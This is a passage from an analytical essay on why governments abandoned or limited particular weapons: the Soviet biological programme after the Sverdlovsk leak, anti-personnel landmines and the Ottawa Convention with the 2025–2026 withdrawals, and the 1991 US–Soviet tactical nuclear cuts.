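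Several institutions also gained from continuing. The programme brought money to Ovchinnikov's part of the Academy of Sciences and preserved Smirnov's directorate, which he led until 1985. Very few people had permission to know about the programme, so a critic elsewhere in the government would have had trouble finding out what it was doing. The Politburo under Leonid Brezhnev left most military questions to the Ministry of Defence. It began to discuss the programme in November 1986, under Mikhail Gorbachev, but the proposal was to destroy the stocks and keep everything else. According to Leitenberg, military officials routinely lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo.

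Outside pressure increased only after the director of a Soviet weapons institute defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then raised the programme with Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. The defector had done more to expose it than the 66 deaths from the Sverdlovsk leak, because he could explain what he had seen and the Soviet government could no longer reach him.

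An accident can change a policy only if someone who knows about it and has the power to object does so. The Dugway accident killed only sheep, yet it had political consequences in the United States because Congress and the public heard about it. Comparing it with Sverdlovsk suggests that secrecy helped the Soviet programme survive, but the two countries also differed in other ways. Soviet citizens could not have voted the government out even if they had learned the truth in 1979, and officials who thought the Americans were cheating might have continued the programme anyway. The United States had also given up its programme even though most of it was secret. A more open Soviet Union might have ended its programme sooner, but the Sverdlovsk leak cannot show that it would have.

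### Yeltsin's admission and the laboratories still closed

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region when the leak happened. In 1992, as president of Russia, he admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological programme in violation of the treaty. That May, a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause" of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He gave no details, and the chairman of his disarmament committee then publicly doubted that the infection had come from the military facility.

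Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop, but the officials who had run it kept their posts. In September 1992 Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military biological laboratories, but negotiations over the visits ended without agreement in 1996. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia returned to the position that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research. Western aid programmes opened the former Biopreparat and agricultural sites, where visitors found legitimate civilian work, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Leitenberg could not say whether or when the offensive programme had ended.

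The American government says that the Soviet offensive programme never ended. According to The Washington Times (2025), the government's annual compliance report, published in April 2025, described a Russian offensive programme that had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one. Russia denies having any such programme. The American judgement may well be correct, but it comes from a rival government and is no substitute for an inspection.

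RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets*, an investigation from September 2026, adds some circumstantial evidence. It concerns a closed research centre on Lisy Island, in a reservoir north-west of Moscow. Libertatea's *Insula secretă din Rusia unde ar putea fi ascunse secrete*, a Romanian newspaper's summary of the findings, reports that builders finished the new complex in autumn 2025. The centre's head, Vladimir Maksimov, used to work at a military institute that the United States sanctioned in 2020 over alleged weapons work. Leitenberg thinks the timing of the construction and the appointment of former military researchers point to a possible expansion of military work under civilian cover. He also suggests the water may serve as an extra barrier if a germ escapes.

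None of this establishes that the centre makes weapons, since vaccine research on dangerous viruses would need similar staff and a similarly isolated site. UNN's *A biolaboratory complex was created on an island* reports stronger claims that Ukrainian military intelligence made in August 2026, including that soldiers guarding the island were afraid of infection. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its claims need independent support. Russia has also made accusations. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* reports that in May 2026 Russia's representative in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The treaty still has no inspectors who could check either country's laboratories.

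## Anti-personnel landmines and the Ottawa Convention

Nobody could hide the harm landmines did the way the Soviet government could hide what had killed people in Sverdlovsk. Armies had lost their own men to mines since the 1940s, and by the 1990s civilians were dying in dozens of countries. In 1997 governments agreed on a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, largely because the mines stayed dangerous long after the fighting stopped. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 and 2026 five European states left because they feared Russia. These five had changed their minds about how much they needed mines, both before they gave them up and before they took them back, while mines remained as hard to control as ever.

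### Why a mine leaves its user's control

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that its victim sets off. According to *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), a study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross, a typical one contains 10 to 250 grams of explosive and goes off under a weight of 5 to 50 kilograms, compared with 100 to 300 kilograms for an anti-tank mine. Some are set off by a tripwire rather than by pressure, and some jump to stomach height before they explode. Armies lay anti-personnel mines to slow attackers and steer them towards waiting guns. They often mix them with anti-tank mines so that enemy soldiers cannot simply lift the anti-tank mines by hand.

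A soldier chooses where to lay a mine, but it explodes whenever someone sets it off, whether that person is an enemy, a comrade or a farmer. Nobody can stop the mine without going back to remove it. The American Claymore shows that this lack of control depends on the design. The Claymore is a controllable weapon when a soldier fires it by wire at a target he can see, but it becomes a mine when someone fits it with a tripwire.

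Even a mine's location can change after it is laid. South African engineers maintaining the minefields around their camps found that some mines had moved 30 centimetres through the soil and others were floating after heavy rain. In the Himalayas, mines slid downhill with the snow. Maps are then wrong, and fences rarely last. Villagers in Zimbabwe took down the fences around minefields left from the Rhodesian war. Mines there killed at least 66 people and maimed about 400 between 1980 and the mid-1990s.

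Time makes the problem much worse for civilians than for soldiers. One estimate in the study gives a person crossing a typical minefield about a 10 per cent chance of stepping on a mine. An attacker may cross only once. If a farmer crosses n times by different paths, his chance of stepping on one is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which comes to 65 per cent after ten crossings and 96 per cent after thirty. The sum ignores what farmers learn about safe paths, but it explains how a mine can be a weak obstacle to an army and a serious danger to a village.

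### Korea and Vietnam

American commanders knew that mines could injure their own men. An army field manual quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Mine Warfare in Korea* instructed them not to lay scattered, unmarked mines unless they were abandoning the ground or "the unit can sustain the losses" of returning to it. The manual treated harm to the army's own side (H in the rule) as something to weigh when laying mines, rather than a reason to do without them.

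In Korea, Chinese shelling and heavy rain destroyed the markings around United Nations minefields. Five Australians were killed or injured when they walked into an unmarked field that Canadians had laid around an outpost. According to the Red Cross study, some patrols were so afraid of the supposedly safe lanes that they went no further than the edge of their own minefields, which left their positions less secure. The study gives no total for soldiers hurt by their own side's mines in Korea.

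The figures for Vietnam are larger but easier to misread. Human Rights Watch's *Mine Warfare in Vietnam* attributes 33 per cent of American casualties and 28 per cent of American deaths to mines. The enemy had laid most of these mines, but according to a 1969 Marine division order, 90 per cent of the components in enemy mines and booby traps were American. Many came from unexploded shells and refuse rather than minefields. This was a loss of custody as well as control, because the Americans could not keep the enemy from obtaining their explosives.

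The clearest case of mines harming the side that laid them comes from Phuoc Tuy province in southern Vietnam, where Australian troops laid an 11-kilometre barrier of 30,000 mines. Viet Cong fighters lifted about 10,000 of them and used them against the Australians. A captured North Vietnamese fighter described how he disarmed the same type of mine in an American field. He felt through the grass for the fuse, slid a flat stick under the mine to hold down the anti-lifting device, and made both safe with wire. Tollefsen and Evans, two Red Cross officials who work on weapons and armed forces, attribute 55 Australian deaths and some 250 injuries to the Phuoc Tuy minefield. These were about a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war.

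Colonel Sidney Berry, an American brigade commander in Vietnam, wrote that minefields "often do more damage to friends than to enemies". His division did not normally use them, because it moved too often to guard them. But the United States did not give up mines after the war. By 1990 it had about 19 million, including newer types that destroyed themselves after a set time.

### The audit of the 1991 Gulf War

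American forces took 2.2 million mines to the Gulf and reported using about 118,000, all of them self-destructing. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the armed services could not supply evidence that the mines had killed any Iraqis, destroyed equipment or restricted Iraqi movement. That does not prove the mines were useless, because the records were poor and an enemy who avoids a minefield leaves little evidence.

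The audit found that mines caused 81 of the 1,364 American casualties, or 6 per cent. None of the 81 was attributed to an American mine, but nobody had identified the type of mine in 46 cases. Human Rights Watch attributes a much higher share to mines, a third of Americans killed in action, but the audit's 1,364 casualties also include accidents and illness.

The audit does document fear of being hurt by American mines. An official review after the war reported that "commanders were afraid to use conventional and scatterable mines" because they might kill their own side. The army had restricted training with live mines because it was dangerous. One officer told the auditors that his unit had suffered ten casualties from M-16 mines while preparing in Germany for the war. A later ICRC review by ten officers cites evidence that coalition troops were ordered to avoid areas where their own aircraft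 had scattered mines. This fear may help explain why the Americans used only about one in twenty of the mines they had brought, although an army planning a rapid advance had little need of minefields anyway.

The self-destruct devices also seem to have worked less well than promised. The Pentagon claimed that only one mine in 10,000 would fail, which implies about 12 failures among 118,000 mines. A contractor clearing one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported 1,977. The Department of Defense called this count unreliable because it included 746 anti-tank mines of one type, and American forces had fired only 432 of that type. The department was right to question that number, but the contractor also reported 1,231 mines of other types, about a hundred times the expected total. These included 841 of the 27,535 anti-personnel mines that American aircraft had dropped, or 3 per cent.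 That is in line with one passage in the army's own field manual, which gave an expected self-destruct failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent for scattered mines.

The United States kept its cluster weapons even though they also endangered its own troops. Their unexploded bomblets caused 80 of the casualties in the Gulf, almost as many as all mines together, and the contractor found nearly 118,000 unexploded bomblets and similar munitions in the same sector. The Pentagon responded by planning better fuses and safer procedures.

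### The Red Cross study

The Red Cross called for a total ban in February 1994, but at treaty talks the following year many governments insisted that their armies needed mines. The Red Cross commissioned the 1996 study to test that claim. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance, wrote the main text. A historian searched military libraries, and the study covered 26 conflicts since 1940 using only open sources. Officers from several countries met in Geneva in February 1996 to agree on the conclusions. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed them.

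The study found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines played a major part in the outcome. In Rhodesia, infiltrators with shovels crossed a mine belt 25 metres wide in about two hours, and they still got through after the army widened it to two kilometres. In 1991 American troops expected to need 18 hours to break through Iraqi positions protected by mines but took two. The study also concluded that armies had underestimated how many casualties mines caused among their own troops and how much mines restricted their movement. In 1994 the commander of the Swedish army asked his government to withdraw one type because it was "as dangerous to us as to the enemy".

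Armies had rarely laid, marked and cleared mines as their own manuals required. The best exception was the wars between India and Pakistan, in which disciplined armies fought briefly over valuable farmland, mapped their minefields and cleared them soon afterwards. Civilian casualties were negligible. This suggests a careful user can overcome much of the persistence problem, but according to the study, the necessary conditions were uncommon.

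There are good reasons to be cautious about the study. The Red Cross already supported a ban, and much of the evidence came from Blagden's own visits and observations. The officers who endorsed the conclusions did so in a personal capacity. A different panel of military experts, convened by the Red Cross in January 1994, had unanimously called mines legitimate weapons with no viable alternative. Since both panels were unanimous, their opposing verdicts may depend a good deal on who was invited. The study's main test was also demanding, since few weapons decide a war by themselves. General Sir Hugh Beach, who endorsed the conclusions, made a more defensible claim to the British parliament, that the small military effect of mines was not worth the suffering they caused. A 1994 study commissioned by the Pentagon likewise found that anti-personnel mines had much more limited uses than anti-tank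 mines.

Australia's defence minister objected to the study's account of Vietnam. He wrote that Australian troops had carefully fenced, marked and recorded their minefields, and had cleared them before they left. He may well have been right, but the Viet Cong had moved Australian mines to other places, where the records did not help the soldiers who encountered them.

When ten officers reviewed the study in 2004, they reaffirmed it but conceded that later research had found a role for mines. They argued that other weapons, or existing weapons used differently, could fill that role. In the rule's terms, they accepted that mines had some value (V) but thought the value of the best controllable substitute (S) was now almost as high. South Africa had already built such a substitute on its border. It mounted Claymores on six-metre poles and linked them to sensors, and a soldier in an armoured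 post had to confirm each shot. When apartheid ended, operators could switch off the sensors and easily remove the weapons.

### The self-destruct rule of 1996

States that wanted to keep mines proposed designing them to stop working after a set time. A 1907 treaty had set a precedent by restricting sea mines that drifted out of control. In 1996 governments amended the mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons without banning most of them. The amended protocol required anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, for example by aircraft or artillery, to destroy themselves within 30 days, with a failure rate of no more than 10 per cent. They also needed a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 could still function as a mine after 120 days. Armies could still lay long-lasting mines by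 hand if they marked and guarded the area.

For 1,000 mines that only just meet the standard, the result is as follows.

| Time after laying | Mines still in one piece | Mines that still work |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 days | 100 | up to 100 |
| 120 days | 100 | 1 |

The back-up has to work in 99 of every 100 mines whose self-destruct device has failed. This is harder than working in 99 of every 100 mines chosen at random, because a bad landing that broke the self-destruct device may also have damaged the back-up.

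The rule allows only one working mine in every 1,000 after four months, whereas humanitarian mine clearance aims to remove 99.6 per cent of mines, which would leave four. But a clearance team cannot tell the working mine from the 99 dead ones, so it has to treat all 100 as live. Fear can also keep people away when there is very little danger. In Mozambique, people deserted a community of about 10,000 for four years because of rumours about mines, and a team that spent three months clearing its central village found four mines.

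The rule would have allowed up to 11,800 of the Americans' 118,000 Gulf War mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and up to 118 to still work after 120 days. The contractor's 1,977 embarrassed the Pentagon but would have been well within the 30-day limit, though other sectors may have held many more. How many still worked is unknown, but former employees of the contractor believed they had seen some explode by themselves more than a year after the war.

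Campaigners had other reasons for rejecting this answer, and the Red Cross study had set out most of them before governments adopted the final text. A self-destructing mine is as indiscriminate as any other while it is active. Aircraft and rockets can scatter hundreds within minutes, and nobody can mark or map them accurately, so an army might use far more of them than it would bury by hand. Poorer states did not want to pay for expensive mines while richer states declared the cheap ones unlawful, so they might keep making the old type. The last two objections were reasonable predictions about how states would behave, but they do not show that the devices could not be made to work.

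### The treaty and the states outside it

Governments that wanted a complete ban negotiated one outside the usual United Nations forum. They adopted the text in Oslo in September 1997 and signed it in Ottawa that December, and it entered into force in March 1999. Members of the Ottawa Convention may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they must destroy their stocks and clear mines from their land. The ban applies to any mine designed to explode when a person comes near or touches it, including self-destructing mines. It does not cover anti-tank mines or Claymores that a soldier triggers.

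Military usefulness helps explain why governments banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-tank mines. Anti-tank mines also persist and kill civilians. In Mozambique, a single mine killed all 18 people on a trailer. But the Red Cross study accepted that anti-tank mines had real military value, while military officers considered anti-personnel mines replaceable.

For countries such as Mozambique, persistent mines also harmed their own side, because the mines were in their own fields. For a country that expects to lay its mines abroad, most of that harm falls on foreigners and influences the decision only through its political and legal consequences (P). This difference helps explain why some states joined and others did not, but it cannot explain every case. India, which had reason to consider itself a responsible user, stayed out. Russia and China kept to older military doctrine, and the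 Red Cross study supposed that the cost of modifying their mines made them reluctant to change. South Korea, which faced a large North Korean army across a fortified border, also stayed out.

### American policy since 1992

The United States came close to giving up only the mines it could not control. In October 1992, before there was a treaty to join, it banned exports of anti-personnel mines (USINFO, 2003). In 1996 a presidential directive limited its two main types of long-lasting mine to Korea and to training for mine clearance. Human Rights Watch's *Retired Generals Renew Call for Total Antipersonnel Mine Ban* (1997) reports that the United States planned to destroy three-quarters of its four million long-lasting mines and none of its ten million self-destructing ones.

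This is what one would expect from a government worried about persistence, and the United States was willing to act partly alone. But it wanted an exception for Korea, where it considered mines most valuable. According to Human Rights Watch's *Recommendations*, it sought permission to use both persistent and self-destructing mines there, and self-destructing mines everywhere else. The other negotiators refused, and President Bill Clinton did not sign. He called the treaty a threat to the "safety and security of our men and women in uniform", as The Intercept's *While Stockpiling Banned Landmines, U.S. Boasts About Its Record of Clearing Them* (2016) recounts. Some officers with experience in Korea disagreed. James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded American forces there, said in 1997 that the mines' "minimal" usefulness was offset by the trouble they caused for mobile warfare,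 according to the Quaker lobbying group FCNL.

Since then American policy has usually changed with the president. In 1998 Clinton told the Pentagon to find alternatives so that it could stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003. In 2004 George W. Bush dropped the goal of joining the treaty but promised to give up long-lasting mines after 2010. Barack Obama announced in 2014 that the United States would follow the treaty everywhere except Korea, and Donald Trump lifted that limit for self-destructing mines in 2020. Joe Biden restored it in 2022, but in November 2024 he agreed to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines that would stop working after a set time. In December 2025 Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly ordered an end to Biden's restrictions.

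The technology changed little during these reversals, so presidents must have been weighing the same loss of control differently. Long-lasting mines have remained the least popular type. This supports the view that American governments cared about how long mines stay active, although they may also have found old mines easy to give up once they had newer ones.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

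Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Polish and Baltic defence ministers argued in March 2025 that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed freedom to use any weapon that might help defend NATO's eastern border. Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, so in a war with Russia these countries would have faced mines without any of their own.

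Their position has strengths. A small army with a long border needs to slow an invader until reinforcements arrive, and mines can do that without soldiers posted along the whole border. The five would lay mines mainly on their own territory, which gives them good reason to map and later clear them. They could also prepare in peacetime, so they may come closer to the careful Indian and Pakistani practice than most armies have. But nobody can be sure of mapping mines accurately during a fighting retreat. Blagden raised this objection in 1996 against Finland, which then wanted to keep mines and did not join the treaty until 2012. He added that an attack from the east would consist mostly of armoured troops equipped to break through minefields.

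On 18 July 2025, Ukraine announced that it would suspend the treaty's operation while it was at war with Russia, rather than withdraw. A member that withdraws during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends, so withdrawing would not have freed Ukraine during the war. Human Rights Watch (2026) says suspension is unlawful and Ukraine remains fully bound. Ukraine has since acquired, made and used new anti-personnel mines, including types that drones deliver.

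*Landmine Monitor 2026*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, lists Poland among five states that appear to be producing or developing anti-personnel mines. Poland said in December 2025 that it planned to make them for the first time since the Cold War, partly for its eastern border. Finland, Latvia and Lithuania have said they intend to develop or acquire them.

The report counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, including 1,891 in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria. It puts the civilian share at 84 per cent, probably excluding people whose status was unknown, because the 5,078 civilians counted are 73 per cent of the full total. The count also covers explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, and cannot measure the future effects of the five withdrawals. The treaty still has 162 members, including three that joined recently,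 and members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

### The Red Cross reply

In November 2025, Tollefsen and Evans answered the withdrawing states, arguing that mines have lost their military value because drones and other sensors can watch a border continuously and precise weapons can strike targets there. Unlike a minefield, these weapons can be redirected when the enemy moves. Modern equipment also clears paths through minefields faster, and marshes along parts of these borders already slow an attacker.

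They note that Russian and Norwegian analyses of the first 1,000 days of the war in Ukraine provide no significant evidence of a measurable advantage from anti-personnel mines. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, reports from the war rarely separate anti-personnel from anti-tank mines, so an advantage that nobody measured separately would not appear in them. Ukraine has as much experience of fighting with drones as any country, and it still chose to make mines. It may have done so out of desperation, but its choice suggests that drones have not fully replaced mines for an army short of soldiers.

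Their argument about cost is less persuasive. They compare a surveillance system costing about $2,000 with an American artillery shell that would cost $13,500 at today's prices. But by the audit's figures each shell holds 36 mines, or $375 a mine, and the Red Cross study put the price of a simple hand-laid mine at about $3. Their argument is stronger when they include the cost of clearance, which the study estimated at $200 to $1,000 per mine.

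They also object to self-destructing mines on military grounds. A commander who does not know which mines have failed to self-destruct cannot tell where it is safe for his own troops to go, as coalition commanders found in 1991. This may matter less to the five states than it did to the Americans, who were advancing. An army that expects to defend fixed positions has less need to cross its own minefields, at least until it counter-attacks.

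## The withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

In 1991 the American government feared that the Soviet Union might lose custody of its nuclear weapons. On 27 September President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would give up most of its short-range nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Eight days later the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised similar cuts. Officials call these promises, and further ones made in January 1992, the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Fear about Soviet custody explains why Bush acted when he did, but it explains less well which weapons he gave up, because the American armed services had little use left for most of them.

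### Why short-range weapons were hard to guard

A tactical, or nonstrategic, nuclear weapon is meant for use on or near a battlefield rather than against targets on another continent. These weapons included artillery shells, warheads for short-range missiles, land mines, depth bombs and bombs for fighter aircraft. According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, the United States had 7,165 of them in 1991 and the Soviet Union had between 15,000 and 21,700. The Soviet range is wide because Moscow never published a figure.

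*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that tactical nuclear weapons worried American officials more than long-range missiles did because the tactical weapons were widely dispersed, smaller and easier to move. A nuclear artillery shell has to be light enough for a gun crew to handle, so a thief could take one more easily than an intercontinental missile in a silo.

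Numbers made the problem worse. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each weapon has a one in 10,000 chance of going missing during a year of political upheaval. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing at least one of N weapons is

1 − 0.9999ᴺ

which comes to 78 per cent for 15,000 weapons and 30 per cent for 3,590, Corin's figure for the Russian stock in 2001. Real losses would not be independent, because a mutinous garrison would take everything in its depot. The number of depots and the loyalty of their guards therefore matter at least as much as the number of weapons.

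The Soviet Union had a particular problem with loyalty, because many of its weapons depots were in republics that wanted to leave the union. A new government could claim the depots on its territory without having to steal a weapon. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a loose opposition coalition with its own armed wing, tried to seize nuclear weapons. The attempt failed, and the Soviet military began moving tactical weapons out of most of the republics before Bush made any proposal.

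### From the coup to the announcement

On 19 August 1991, the day before eight republics were due to sign a treaty turning the Soviet Union into a confederation, hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, but during it the US government was unsure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. American intelligence had noticed "anomalies" involving the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the long-range missiles. Control of the arsenal remained in doubt after Gorbachev returned, because Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan now seemed likely to become independent with nuclear weapons on their soil.

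In early September Bush told his advisers to prepare new disarmament proposals, and he announced them about three weeks later. Very few people knew of the work, and the State Department joined only at the last moment. Bush informed Gorbachev, the Russian president Boris Yeltsin and his main European allies just hours before he spoke. A negotiated treaty would have allowed proper consultation, but it might have taken years, and the Soviet Union dissolved three months after the announcement.

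The planners worked so quickly because officials had already done much of the thinking. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had earlier asked his staff how useful tactical nuclear weapons were. They recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery. It was expensive and trouble-prone, and more accurate conventional weapons had made it largely obsolete. Paul Wolfowitz and the Pentagon's civilian policy staff strongly opposed the idea. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from ships since the mid-1980s.

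Corin writes that Bush's cuts went deeper than Scowcroft and the Joint Chiefs had advocated. Sokov and Potter say the Joint Chiefs' first package was bolder than the final one. It would have eliminated every tactical weapon at sea, they say, but Pentagon civilians insisted on keeping some cruise missile warheads in storage. The two accounts may describe different stages, with the officers asking for more after the coup improved their chances of getting it.

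Under the initiative, the United States brought home about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 warheads for the Lance missile from Europe, and destroyed them along with another 400 such weapons stored in America. It also removed nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. It destroyed about half of the naval stock and stored the rest, including the nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. Bush also took strategic bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps, but the American cuts did not depend on its doing so.

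### Gorbachev's reply and the additions of January 1992

An American delegation landed in Moscow on 5 October to argue for a positive response. Shortly afterwards, the Soviet Foreign Ministry gave the delegation's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would make that evening, which offered more than any of the Americans had expected. The Soviet Union would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles. It would put its naval tactical weapons and air-defence warheads into "central storage" and destroy some of them.

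Koch suggests that the promise to destroy weapons helped Moscow recover them. A republic might refuse to hand over warheads that would enlarge the Russian arsenal, but it had less reason to object if Russia was going to dismantle them and the United States was dismantling its own.

The Soviet Union ceased to exist in December. On 28 January 1992 Bush announced a second set of measures, all concerning long-range forces, such as a limit of 20 B-2 bombers. The next day Yeltsin confirmed that Russia would keep Gorbachev's promises and specified what fraction of the weapons the vaguer ones covered.

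| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched | Destroy all | Destroy all |
| Air-defence warheads | No pledge | Destroy half, store the rest |
| Naval | Withdraw all, destroy about half | Withdraw all, destroy a third |
| Air-delivered | Keep, with fewer in Europe | Destroy half |
| Total in 1991 | 7,165 | 15,000–21,700 |
| Total in 2001 | 1,670 | 3,590 |

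By spring 1992 Russia had withdrawn the tactical weapons from the other republics. Corin estimates that the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service on both sides. That is close to the smallest reduction these totals allow, and the largest is about 23,600. Sokov and Potter's figure of at least 25,000 is higher still, probably because it includes later cuts.

The whole American stockpile, including strategic weapons, fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later. The initiatives account for only part of this drop. Bush gave up about 2,100 ground-launched weapons, a fifth of the reduction. Even the entire decline in American tactical weapons between 1991 and 2001 would account for only about half of it. The rest presumably came from strategic weapons and from older tactical types, such as atomic demolition charges, that the United States was already retiring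 before Bush's announcement.

### What the fear of losing Soviet weapons explains

In the earlier cases a government worried, or claimed to worry, about controlling its own weapon, but Bush's officials worried only about Soviet ones. The National Security Council's *Tactical Systems Paper* (1991), a draft outline from 31 October, calls the control of tactical weapons "exclusively a Soviet problem". To protect Soviet warheads from "breakaway republics, breakaway units, terrorists or profiteers", it proposes moving them away from operational units and storing their fuses and tritium, a gas used in many warheads, separately, so that anyone who captured a depot would not get a working weapon. The paper also includes the question of whether the United States was prepared to do any of this with its own weapons awaiting dismantlement.

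The rule for comparing cases needs another term to cover this. A state that hopes its rival will follow its example keeps a weapon only if

V − S > H + P + qG

where G is what the state would gain if its rival gave up the matching weapon, and q is how much its own example raises the chance of that. For the United States in 1991, G was large even though H, the danger from its own weapons, was small.

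The value of these weapons to the Americans beyond that of their best substitute (V − S) had also fallen sharply. Accurate conventional weapons were becoming a substitute for nuclear artillery, much as nuclear weapons had made biological weapons dispensable in 1969. The United States had placed tactical weapons in Europe to offset the larger conventional forces of the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved in 1991. Artillery shells fired from western Germany would have landed in eastern Germany, and the two had been one country since October 1990. Bush had already cancelled new nuclear shells for Europe and a replacement for the Lance missile in 1990, and in July of that year NATO had called for removing nuclear artillery from Europe under an agreement with Moscow.

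Opposition to nuclear weapons was growing in Germany and South Korea, which made it politically harder to keep them there. Bush's speech had covered only ground-launched and naval tactical weapons, but by July 1992 the United States had removed every tactical weapon from South Korea. Concern about Soviet custody of nuclear weapons can hardly explain why it removed the others too. The services also stood to save money and trouble. Koch adds that the 1991 war against Iraq had drawn attention to conflicts in which conventional forces would matter most.

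Because V − S was close to zero for nuclear artillery, the United States had reason to give it up even if Moscow did nothing. This fits Koch's finding that the government was fully prepared to act alone. Aircraft bombs are a better test, because NATO still valued them. Gorbachev offered to put his air-delivered tactical weapons into central storage if the United States did the same, and to eliminate all naval tactical weapons on the same condition. On paper, q was close to one. The Americans refused, because accepting the first offer would have removed their last nuclear weapons from Europe. NATO instead cut its bombs there from about 1,400 to 700, according to press reports.

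The refusal suggests that Washington would make only limited concessions to improve Soviet custody of nuclear weapons. This evidence is not conclusive, because both offers repeated old Soviet proposals that Koch thinks Moscow expected to fail, and American officials may have thought that bombs at air bases were safer than shells in the field.

The timing is the best evidence for the custody fear. Proposals to scrap nuclear artillery had met strong opposition inside the Pentagon before the coup, but a larger set of cuts went through within weeks after it. The end of the Warsaw Pact and the budget pressures had developed more slowly, so they do not explain the hurry. The October paper also shows that officials still worried in private after obtaining Gorbachev's promises, when they no longer needed the custody argument to justify the cuts.

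Corin considers many of the fears exaggerated in hindsight, because by early 1991 the Soviet military had already withdrawn its tactical weapons from every republic outside Russia except Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. But those three were the republics that worried Washington most. According to the October paper, Ukraine opposed sending weapons to Russia and could not dismantle them itself. A stronger objection to the fears is that the "anomalies" during the coup involved long-range missiles, so they were only indirect evidence about the safety of artillery shells.

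Soviet leaders had a more direct reason to fear loss of control, since the depots were theirs. But a state that cannot guard a weapon in one place can move it to another without giving it up, so this fear explains why Moscow brought its weapons back to Russia better than it explains why Moscow destroyed so many. Cost was probably one reason for destroying them, because the Soviet economy was failing. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the weapons would have become obsolete and been scrapped anyway. Gorbachev also wanted to improve his standing with Bush.

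### Promises nobody could check

The initiatives had no inspectors, no agreed starting figures and no legal force. Gorbachev had proposed negotiating a binding treaty with verification, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. Bush promised to keep tactical weapons off ships in "normal circumstances", which the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Records on The President's Nuclear Initiative (PNI)* describes as an implicit right to put them back in a crisis.

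The two governments soon disagreed about what "central storage" meant. The Americans took it to mean depots far from the ships and aircraft that would use the weapons. The Russians took it to mean any depot run by the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the defence ministry that looks after nuclear warheads, including some on naval bases. Both readings dealt with custody, since specialist guards held the weapons either way, but only the American one made returning the weapons to service slow.

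At first each side sent the other detailed reports on its progress, but the Russian ones became less informative and then stopped. Russia later claimed to have cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent, and a Russian general said in 2007 that this exceeded the 64 per cent it had promised. Without a starting figure, it is hard to tell how many weapons were left. On Corin's range for 1991, a 75 per cent cut could leave anything from 3,750 to about 5,400. American figures could be confusing too. The United States promised to eliminate 850 Lance warheads, supposedly its whole stock, but records show that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

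The United States finished its cuts in 2003. In 2004 Russia said the initiatives were a goodwill gesture and no longer bound it, but Sokov and Potter think it kept reducing its stock and, a few years later, had completed most of what it had promised. In 2018 Russia's Foreign Ministry called the initiatives "fully relevant for us today". A treaty might not have lasted any longer. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons and did have inspections, expired in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

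### Russia's remaining stock and Belarus

In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that Russia has about 1,794 tactical warheads, though they have little confidence in the exact number. They assign 767 to the navy, 488 to the air force, 307 to air, missile and coastal defence, and 232 to ground-launched ballistic missiles. ExchangeMonitor (2026) cites estimates that Russia has about ten times as many tactical weapons as the United States.

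The estimated 232 warheads are the hardest to reconcile with the 1991 withdrawal. Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to destroy every warhead for short-range missiles, and Russia said in 2007 that it had eliminated its ground-launched warheads. If the estimate is right, Russia has since brought back a kind of weapon it had given up. Many of the 232 would be for the Iskander, a mobile missile that can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead.

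Russia keeps tactical nuclear weapons partly to offset NATO's stronger conventional forces. The Americans made the same argument about the Warsaw Pact during the Cold War. Each side has valued these weapons most when its conventional forces looked weaker. Losses in Ukraine have probably increased their value to Russia, but the large expansion that American commanders predicted in 2020 has not happened.

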